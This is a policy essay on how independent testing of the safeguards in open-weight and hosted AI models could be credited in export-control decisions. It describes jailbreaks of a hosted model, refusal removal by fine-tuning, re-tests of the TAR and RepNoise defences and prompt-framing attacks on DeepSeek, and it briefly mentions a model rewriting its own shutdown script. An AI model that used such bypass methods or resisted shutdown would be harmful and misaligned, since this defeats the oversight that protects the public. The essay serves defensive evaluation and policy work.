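Strong encryption can hide a foreign army's messages from American spies, so the Commerce Department controls exports of products that contain it. Mass-market products such as phones and messaging apps get much lighter treatment and can go to most countries without a licence. The conditions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls:

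- The public can buy the product through ordinary retail channels.
- The user can't easily change its cryptographic functions.
- The user can install it without substantial help from the supplier.
- The maker will give the authorities technical details if they need to check the other conditions.

Without the condition on changes, a company could export a product with limited encryption and let customers strengthen it themselves. But the regulations don't define "easily" or set a minimum number of hours for the change, and many makers decide for themselves whether their products qualify. The condition also refers only to the user, although a specialist might be able to make the change in an afternoon.

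One specialist can remove a restriction for everyone. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were short. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States, but the international version mostly used 40-bit keys, which were far easier to break. In 1997 Farrell McKay, a programmer in Australia, released Fortify, a free program that switched the international version to 128 bits. Few users could have done this themselves, but anyone could run McKay's program. Similarly, anyone can download an AI model after someone else has removed its safeguards.

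By contrast, a programmer who posts encryption source code for anyone to download generally needs no licence from the department, even though any competent reader can change the code. An open-weight model is more like this code than like a finished app, so the mass-market rule is a weaker precedent than it seems.

### Anti-tamper protection in exported weapons

A country that buys an American missile might take it apart, let a spy photograph its circuits or lose it on a battlefield. The Defense Department therefore has its weapons programmes identify the technology that gives each weapon its advantage, and protect that technology with anti-tamper measures. These are meant to deter, delay or detect attempts to extract it. Engineers might encrypt the software, for example, or coat a chip so that removing the coating destroys the chip.

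*The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) explains that anti-tamper measures aim to make extraction so slow and expensive that a newer generation has replaced the technology by the time anyone succeeds. If an opponent needs eight years to extract the design of a missile's guidance system, and the United States replaces the system after six, the opponent learns about a design that American forces no longer rely on. A replacement that took ten years would give the opponent two years to exploit the old system.

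Anti-tamper protection also affects which weapons the United States will sell abroad. Officials reviewing a proposed sale can ask for stronger protection in the export version, offer a less capable version or refuse the sale. Adding protection to a finished weapon is expensive, so in 2011 Congress created a pilot programme to design protection into weapons during development. AI developers have a similar reason to plan ahead, because they have to filter training data before they train a model on it.

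The delay is only part of what protects an exported weapon. The American government chooses the buyer, who promises to guard the weapon and not to pass it on without permission. When the government notifies Congress of a major sale, it routinely acknowledges that an advanced adversary could use captured parts to develop countermeasures. It also reports whether the buyer can protect the technology about as well as the United States does. American officials later check some weapons, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles, by serial number, and they can withhold spare parts and future sales from a buyer who breaks the terms. Someone who downloads model weights has made no such promises and needs no spare parts, so a built-in safeguard has to provide all the protection.

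### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The Commerce Department's export regulations cover software and technology as well as physical goods, but they exclude most published material. Under section 734.7, material is published if the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from an open website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion to the First Amendment, which protects free access to information. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download should therefore need no export licence, though it might need one to send the same weights privately to a single foreign partner.

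The department can make exceptions. Since 2020 it has kept control over certain files for making guns with 3D printers, even when somebody posts them online. Such files can spread quickly. In 2013 people downloaded the design of one plastic pistol about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded its removal. A similar exception could cover dangerous model weights, but it would have to apply before the developer published them.

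#### The January 2025 rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with computer chips, but it also created a control on the weights of advanced closed models. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Officials would normally have approved exports to 18 places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refused the rest.

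The rule did not cover open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that it also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The bureau judged at the time that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

The exemption for weaker closed models depends only on how their power compares with the open-weight model's, not on whether the open-weight model's safeguard still holds. The EU code's exemption from security against theft works the same way.

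Built-in safeguards did not affect whether a developer could publish a model. The control did not apply to a model once its weights were public, whether it had no safeguards or had withstood a year of attacks.

#### Withdrawal, and the position now

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It called this a rescission, but GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that a year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and the department had only begun to repeal it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

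The bureau finally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The document's new restrictions concern advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The United States therefore has no dedicated export control on model weights, open or closed. General restrictions, such as those on military-intelligence users in certain countries, can still apply to unpublished weights. The department can also notify a single company in writing that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in June 2026.

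### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two hosted versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was released to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block potentially dangerous requests. A week earlier, the White House issued an executive order on voluntary cooperation over new models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing.

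Two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reports that the White House consulted the National Security Agency, which believed the guardrails could be removed.

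On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either version, whether in the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the requirement as the first known use of American export powers against a particular frontier model.

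#### What each side said

Officials said Anthropic had left them no choice. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Another accused the company of recklessness, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials were also worried about China gaining access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

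A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

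The disagreement was partly about what counts as a failed safeguard. A narrow bypass gets one kind of help from a model, while a universal bypass unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing, including work by the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had found no universal bypass of Fable 5, but it expected someone to find one eventually. It planned to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for attacks so that it could shut them down.

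A narrow bypass can still be serious if the help it releases is dangerous enough, so the officials' concern wasn't unreasonable. They also had a warning from a major cloud company and little time to assess it. The important question was whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

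#### Whether using a model is an export

The controls also had a doubtful legal basis. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely wasn't an export. A bill in Congress would extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests it may not already have them.

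The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the department might reply that access to a hosted model amounts to handing over the technology, since a foreign laboratory could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer might be able to reconstruct the source code from it.

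A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### What changed before the controls ended

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

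In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI, the government's testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. However, the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

If a safeguard blocked 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent of the others, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. On a hosted service, the company can notice the failed attempts and close the account before they make that many. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

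Anthropic promised the government that it would look for and fix security risks, collaborate on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane criticises the lack of defined criteria, notice or an appeal. The department in effect gave partial credit to an imperfect safeguard, but other developers couldn't tell from the settlement how good their own safeguards would have to be.

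Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily other people can find it. A public copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed would score high on the last three, because it answers every kind of request and anyone can download it. Its overall severity would depend mainly on whether a substitute already existed.

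The episode depended on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being hosted models. Anthropic could withdraw them within hours, add a classifier and bring them back without leaving an unprotected older version in circulation. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have come three days too late. By then, people would have downloaded them about 300,000 times, at the rate they were downloading gpt-oss-120b.

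### What a rule for open weights would need

An export rule can credit a safeguard in open weights for delaying removal only if officials decide before the weights are published. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the department has a stronger claim over weights than over a hosted model's answers. But under the present exclusion, it loses that claim when the developer posts the weights. It would need an exception, like the one for gun files, that keeps sufficiently dangerous weights under export control until the developer has permission to publish them.

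Such a licence could conflict with the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court found that licensing encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech, though it later withdrew the decision to rehear the case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it's unclear whether weights are speech. A clear standard, a deadline for officials and a quick appeal would be sensible starting points, and the June controls had none of them.

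#### A defined test

"Not easily changed" is too vague a standard for a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack. The rule would need something closer to the rating on a safe, which states how long the safe can withstand a break-in with specified tools. For example, a developer might have to show that a skilled team with $100,000 and 60 days couldn't restore the model's hacking ability above a set score. Developers would then know the requirement before training the model, while they could still filter the data.

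#### A time limit

An ordinary export licence usually lasts four years, and when it expires the company has to stop shipping. An expiry date has no effect on weights that are already public, so the limit would have to apply to the evidence instead. A test result might be valid for 90 days, and a developer who hadn't released the weights by then would have to test again against newer methods and better AI agents.

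Officials would also need to limit how much delay they count. If they expected a safeguard to last four months, they would have to judge the risk from the fifth month onwards as though the safeguard were gone, and approve the release only if that risk was acceptable too, perhaps because defenders would have finished their work by then. The Defense Department makes a similar judgement when it compares how long an anti-tamper measure will last with when the next generation of weapons is due.

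#### A remedy when the delay ends

Lutnick's right to reimpose controls is useful only while Anthropic can still switch the models off. For open weights, officials would have to rely on takedowns by hosting sites and on defenders ready to respond. The department could also bar the developer from publishing a stronger model with the same kind of safeguard. These steps would limit the harm, but officials would have to refuse the licence if they thought the remaining harm would be unacceptable.

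#### Foreign models and domestic users

American licensing rules wouldn't stop a developer in another country from publishing a substitute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to consider foreign development of an emerging technology, and whether a control would be effective, before they restrict it. If a Chinese company is likely to publish an equally capable model without safeguards in six weeks, refusing a licence delays access to such a model by about six weeks. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

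Just Security opposes export controls on open models and prefers case-by-case assessment. It argues that checking every customer's identity would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. Requiring a licence to publish would avoid the identity checks, but refusing one would also keep the weights from Americans, because a public download can't be limited by nationality.

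## How an independent party could check a claim of durability

An official deciding whether to license a release would need a trustworthy test of the safeguard's durability. Most such tests come from the safeguard's inventors. They tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and they decide when to stop. Even a careful developer can be misled by luck. If an attack works one time in five, a developer who tries it once has an 80 per cent chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who tries it five times has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

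### The re-test of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two defences, TAR and RepNoise, whose inventors had made fairly precise claims. TAR's inventors said at the time that it could withstand 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model until its internal signals for harmful text resemble random noise. Its inventors had reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

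The team, from Princeton and Google, began with the released models and the inventors' own code. RepNoise's code always presented the training examples in the same order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as one without the defence. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had restored little or only some of the model's biology knowledge in the inventors' tests. The best of five runs of each attack scored above 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, close to the unprotected model's score. The inventors' figures fell within the range of the five runs, so the inventors had reported accurately but had run each attack too few times.

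Other small changes also made a difference:

- Attacks succeeded more consistently when the team replaced the inventors' training software with a widely used program.
- A slightly different training schedule, which the inventors hadn't tried, reliably restored most of TAR's missing biology score.
- An early TAR model scored about 25 per cent in the standard question format, no better than guessing. It scored above 45 per cent when the team asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.
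- RepNoise lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, and TAR lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on material unrelated to biological weapons.

Harmless text brought the dangerous knowledge back, so both methods had probably hidden it rather than removed it. A second version of TAR fixed the weakness in the question format but was over-cautious about ordinary biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found an error in the RepNoise tests, where about three-quarters of the examples had appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

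Averages can hide a failure too. Of the 28 attacks used to test TAR, 20 used the same approach and data with different settings, and only two used the kind of fine-tuning that defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left a model's score at 25 per cent and the other two raised it to 65 per cent, the average would be about 28 per cent, which looks reassuring even though two attacks succeeded.

Qi and colleagues want developers to make claims as narrow as a safe's TL-15 rating, specifying whether a safeguard is meant to survive a customer's harmless fine-tuning, a limited set of attacks or any change at all. Testers should then design attacks for that particular safeguard, repeat them, report the worst result and check for damage to the model's other abilities. The team accepts that a safeguard with a modest claim can be useful, and that the two they tested may still make removal harder for some attackers.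 Their evidence covers only those two methods on small models and is of limited use for judging data filtering.

Later work supports the main finding. Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of training and kept the other attack settings fixed, so the rise in harmfulness they saw in all 72 runs can't be due to a lucky choice of settings. They also cite a check from earlier security research, doubling the length of an attack to see whether it does better. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and another defence also failed against simpler methods that need no fine-tuning.

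### Scoring an attack in points

Buyers of secure computer products can't easily test a maker's claims themselves either, so many rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying such products. The maker hires a licensed laboratory to attack the product, and a national certification body oversees the work. According to the evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), the testers act as attackers at one of four levels: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High.

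The laboratory scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points. A harder attack scores higher, and the easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. The method weights time heavily. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, list 1 point for an attack that takes less than a week and 19 for one that takes more than six months.

Suppose that an AI engineer and a biologist need seven weeks to restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model, and that a competent programmer can undo another model's refusals in an afternoon. Both attacks use published methods and ordinary rented computers. They would score roughly as follows:

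| Factor | Highest possible score | Filtered model | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 (over six months) | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 8 (experts in several fields) | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 (closely guarded secrets) | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 10 (difficult to obtain) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 9 (several custom-built tools) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 15 | 3 |

A product whose easiest attack scores below 10 gets no rating. A score of 10 to 13 means it resists a Basic attacker, 14 to 19 an Enhanced-Basic one, 20 to 24 a Moderate one, and 25 or more a High one. The filtered model therefore resists an Enhanced-Basic attacker, and the refusal training gets no rating. If the laboratory counted the rented computers as specialised equipment, worth 4 points, the filtered model would keep the same rating.

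Any open-weight model scores zero for knowledge and access, because the developer has published the files and anyone can work on them for as long as they like. A model whose weights stay secret could score up to 21 points on these two factors combined. To resist a High attacker who uses ordinary equipment, a safeguard in public weights would have to take experts in several fields more than five months to remove.

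The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), the smartcard version of the method, scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, because somebody may publish a script online, and then adds the two scores. For open weights, a laboratory should report the scores separately, because a single total would hide the difference between them. The filtered model would score 15 for the first team and almost nothing for people who download that team's copy.

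Scores also go out of date. If an AI agent did the biologist's work and halved the time, the filtered model's score would fall from 15 to 10. If the agent also let an ordinary programmer replace the AI engineer, the score would fall to 7 and the model would lose its rating.

The method would need changes before laboratories could use it for AI. It has no factor for training data, which was the largest item in the earlier budget for attacking a filtered model. The points also come from expert judgement, so a score of 19 isn't reliably better than 15.

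### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that N independent teams attack a safeguard, each with the same chance p of removing it within the budget, and all of them fail. The probability of this is

(1 − p)^N

The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p, each team's chance of success, is the value at which the probability that all N teams fail is 5 per cent. This is approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 30 teams all fail, p could still be as high as 10 per cent. The table shows how likely later attackers would be to succeed if p were at its upper bound.

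| Teams that all failed | Upper bound on one team's chance | Chance that at least one of 50 later teams succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

The true chance may be far below the bound. For a less pessimistic estimate, a checker could start by treating every value of p as equally likely. After N failures, the chance that at least one of M further teams succeeds is then

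M ÷ (N + M + 1)

After 30 failures, this gives 49 per cent for another 30 teams and 97 per cent for another 1,000.

Hiring more teams soon becomes impractical. At the earlier cost of $63,440 per team, 30 teams would cost about $1.9 million, which a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford. But to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of even one success in 1,000 later attempts was no more than 5 per cent, the developer would need about 58,000 teams to try and fail, at a cost of $3.7 billion.

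These figures assume that the teams are independent. If thirty teams have only five ideas between them, they may count for little more than five teams, and the upper bound for five teams is 45 per cent. The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a later team with twice as much time or a better AI agent.

A successful attack can be more informative than many failures. If a team removes the safeguard after 400 hours, the decision-maker knows that 400 hours can be enough. A checker with money for 30 short attacks would often learn more by spending it on a few long ones that continue until the safeguard fails or the budget runs out.

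### A design for the check

Suppose a developer claims that two experts with $100,000 and 60 days can't raise its filtered model above 35 per cent on a specified biology test. Before any attack begins, the checker should publish the claim, including the budget and the pass mark, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. A precedent is iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard that defines testers' skill levels and estimates the work for each task so that laboratories can plan an evaluation of fixed length.

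Registering the test in advance also makes it harder to hide bad results. If each team has a 50 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard, a developer who quietly hires three teams has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one report that the safeguard held, and could publish only that report.

The testers need the complete weights and a full description of the defence, because attackers will have the weights and may work out how the defence works. Qi and colleagues devised their most reliable attack on TAR after studying how the defence interfered with training, and a team limited to standard attacks might have missed that attack.

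For a filtered model, the developer could also give one team the documents it removed from the training data and have another team find its own. If the first team succeeds in a week and the second still hasn't succeeded after 60 days, most of the delay comes from the scarcity of the data. Security laboratories use a similar shortcut. The cybersecurity agency ENISA's scoring guide for the European certification scheme has rules for product samples whose secrets the testers already know.

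Testers should earn more if they break the safeguard. A laboratory that receives the same fee either way has little reason to keep trying after weeks without success, and one that hopes for more work from the developer may prefer to fail. The checker could pay a fixed fee plus a large bonus for success. A separate judge would confirm that the dangerous ability had returned and that the model was still useful, since testers might otherwise claim the bonus for a model they had ruined.

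The final report should cover successful, failed and untried attacks, including near misses. Under FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, which guides laboratories in Sweden, testers report remaining weaknesses that only an attacker one level above the tested level could exploit. If a team reached 34 per cent on day 60 and its score was still rising, it would technically have failed to break the safeguard, but a decision-maker would want to know how close it came.

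If the safeguard fails before release, the developer can repair it and apply again. A new team should then run the whole test, because the developer may have blocked only the first team's attack. Testers should also repeat the check after release, perhaps every six months and whenever a much better agent appears, so that defenders know whether they still have time to prepare.

A test that succeeds in removing the safeguard also creates the dangerous model that the safeguard was supposed to prevent. The testers should work on isolated machines, use proxy questions such as those in WMDP, and delete the altered weights under supervision. If someone stole an altered copy, the public could get the model without its safeguard before the developer had decided whether to release it. Common Criteria leaves rules on confidentiality and the disposal of evidence to each national scheme, so an AI scheme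 would need its own.

### Who pays and who may publish

It seems fair for developers to pay for the testing, since they benefit from the release, but they might choose lenient testers. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire and assign the laboratories. The public body would also have to check the laboratories' work. Under the Common Criteria, national bodies may do this by questioning the testers about their findings or by repeating the work.

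Governments could pay for tests of the most dangerous models, especially where the testers need secret information. Universities can also run tests, as Princeton did when it re-tested TAR, but academics usually get the weights only after release and choose the models that interest them. Testers inside the company can also have some independence. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's new policy separates the teams that evaluate safety from those that manage releases. This might reduce pressure on the testers, but both teams still work for the company that wants to publish the model.

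Outside testers should be free to publish, without the developer's permission, whether the safeguard failed and how much effort they spent trying to remove it. Otherwise, unfavourable results may never appear. Publishing the method is harder to justify. When researchers find a software flaw, they commonly give the maker time to fix it before they announce the details. A developer can't fix weights that are already public, and publishing the method would end the delay for people who couldn't have found it themselves.

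The safety research organisation FAR.AI leans towards disclosing flaws. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) explains that FAR.AI reports flaws to developers when they can patch them, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community so that companies and policymakers can make informed decisions. If a flaw is kept secret, defenders may continue to rely on a safeguard that criminals have already learned to remove. But defenders mostly need to know that the safeguard failed and how easily. Testers could publish those facts immediately and give the removal method only to the developer, government institutes and researchers who need it to check other models.

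### What outside testers check now

In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that developers of open-weight models tested them thoroughly with their safeguards removed. OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss the following month. Outside testing has since become more common, but much of it examines how models behave as released.

Each of Thinking Machines' four outside testers examined a different area of Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company lists its fine-tuning study, the closest thing to a durability test, separately from this outside work, so it apparently ran that study itself. The study looked for worst-case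 abilities and did not measure how long a safeguard delays an attacker.

FAR.AI's May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured effort but did not change any weights. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct request in areas including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The team then tried three ways of wording or framing requests, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, and each succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time overall. Someone had already posted the fastest method on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without modification.

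This test put the released model under pressure, but the result still limits how much credit its refusals deserve, because anyone who runs the downloaded weights can use the same wording. The 15-minute attack would score close to zero on the Common Criteria's attack-potential scale.

DeepSeek later commissioned an assessment of an updated version, V4 Pro 0813. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek didn't review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. These terms protect well against pressure from the client, although a fixed fee gives the testers no extra reward for finding a weakness.

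In *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, Faisal (2026) describes the assessment as black-box testing, in which the testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. The comparison of shutdown tests with and without DeepSeek's filters therefore measured what the filters contribute, not how long the safeguards in the weights would survive an attack. In *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, Stan (2026) reports that Concordia found improvements but that the safeguards can be bypassed. The assessment appeared more than three months after DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, too late to affect the release decision.

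Government institutes have the staff and security to do more. The UK's AISI has tested leading models since November 2023. Its cyber evaluations of open-weight models, like those of its American counterpart, CAISI, mainly measure the models' capabilities and how far they trail closed models. Both institutes also tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, but only in its hosted form.

*Deep Ignorance*, a study of durability that AISI researchers helped write, comes closer to the check described here than the outside evaluations do, but it tested a safeguard that its own authors had built. An independent check would need a team that had no part in building the safeguard and a budget large enough to give that team a realistic chance of breaking it.

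## A procedure for giving partial credit, and the case against it

Even if an independent test shows that a safeguard lasts 14 weeks, somebody has to decide whether that is long enough. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes matching the openness of a release to the developer's evidence that it is safe. Under this plan, most models could stay open. If a model is dangerous but useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets scientists who want its medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't expose the weights. A model that its developer can't release safely would stay private.

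Özcan and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds for these tiers to government AI institutes and specialists. They also don't explain which tier a model belongs in if its safeguard will work for a few months. Such a model may be too dangerous to publish without the safeguard today, but acceptable by the time the safeguard fails. The seven steps below are one way to decide. Some come from published proposals, but the arithmetic that connects them is only an illustration.

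### The seven steps

The decision-maker first estimates R₁, the marginal risk with the safeguard removed, and compares it with the most risk they will accept. If R₁ is within that limit, the model needs no credit for the safeguard and the assessment can stop. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and Thinking Machines for Inkling. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policies, lists the results of malicious fine-tuning among the minimum evidence for a decision.

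If R₁ is too high, the decision-maker uses the delay measured by independent testers. For the next calculation, the testers need to report the fixed time, s, and the average search time, m, separately.

The third step allows for the number of groups likely to try, n. On average the first success comes after s + m/n, but it will often come sooner, so the average is a poor basis for an irreversible decision. A more cautious figure is the time by which there is only a 10 per cent chance that someone has succeeded:

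s + 0.105 × m/n

The 0.105 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.9. If s is zero and one group would need two years on average, a decision-maker facing 50 groups could rely on about a day and a half of delay. So almost all of a dependable delay has to come from s. None of the company frameworks or laws makes this adjustment.

Fourth, the decision-maker gives no credit for any delay beyond the expected arrival of a substitute. For hacking, AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is a reasonable starting point for predicting that arrival.

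The fifth step is to count the delay only if a named defence will be ready before the delay ends. Somebody must have taken responsibility for the defence, funded it and set a date. Commey similarly wants developers to tie any early access they give defenders to concrete milestones, such as tested patches. The defence also has to work once attackers have the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* calls this adaptation, meaning that it reduces the harm from an ability without reducing how far the ability spreads.

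This rule is deliberately strict. A safeguard that holds off thieves for three months spares some victims even if nobody uses the time. But if nothing has improved when the safeguard fails, the model is as dangerous as it would have been on the first day without it.

Sixth, the decision-maker allows for the chance, q, that the test was badly wrong. A simple estimate uses the record of earlier safeguards that passed the same kind of test:

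q = (early failures + 1) ÷ (safeguards tested + 2)

With no record at all, q is 50 per cent. If eight safeguards have lasted as long as predicted and none has failed early, it is 10 per cent. The EU code's safety margin has a similar purpose, but the code doesn't put a number on it. The credit is then

c = (1 − q) × (risk avoided if the delay lasts as predicted) ÷ (R₁ − R₀)

This treats an early failure as though the model had never had a safeguard.

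The last step is to set an expiry date and plan for early removal. After that date, defenders assume that attackers have the unprotected model, whether or not anyone has seen a copy. Commey recommends stating in advance what would reopen the decision, such as the removal of guardrails, new foreign weights or a failure to deliver promised defences. Reopening the decision won't bring back the weights, but it can speed up the defences and stop the developer from publishing its next model in the same way.

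### Three hypothetical models

All three models in the table are invented. A unit of harm might be a million dollars, R₀ is zero, and q is 10 per cent.

| | Browser hacking | Biology | Barely ahead of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the safeguard | 67 units | 4.4% chance of an epidemic | 5 units |
| Highest acceptable risk | 15 units | 0.1% | 15 units |
| Dependable delay | 14 weeks | 8 months | Not needed |
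| Substitute expected | After 26 weeks | After 9 months | After 5 weeks |
| Defence ready | After 12 weeks | After 24 months | Not needed |
| Delay counted | 14 weeks | None | Not needed |
| Risk after credit | 12.1 units | 4.4% | 5 units |
| Decision | Publish | Keep the weights private | Publish |

#### Browser hacking

The browser model is good at exploiting flaws in web browsers, and its developer has filtered hacking material out of the training data. Testers found that every attacker would need 14 weeks to rebuild that material and then an average of 40 weeks to search. With 20 groups trying, the search adds only about a day and a half to the dependable delay.

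Browser makers have already used a hosted version to find the flaws, and their patches are ready on release day. Without the safeguard, attackers would do 5 units of harm a week until automatic updates had reached nine-tenths of users after 12 weeks, and 0.5 units a week after that. Over the 26 weeks before a substitute appears, the harm comes to

(12 × 5) + (14 × 0.5) = 67 units

If the safeguard lasts 14 weeks, only 12 weeks at the lower rate remain, or 6 units. It therefore avoids 61 units. Allowing for a 10 per cent chance of early failure, the remaining risk is

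67 − (0.9 × 61) = 12.1 units

That is within the limit of 15, so the developer can publish.

The result depends heavily on how long the updates take. Twelve weeks is plausible for browsers that update themselves but, judging by Moody's figures on patching, optimistic for company servers. If the updates took 16 weeks, the safeguard would fail before they were finished, so the delay would earn no credit and the weights would stay private.

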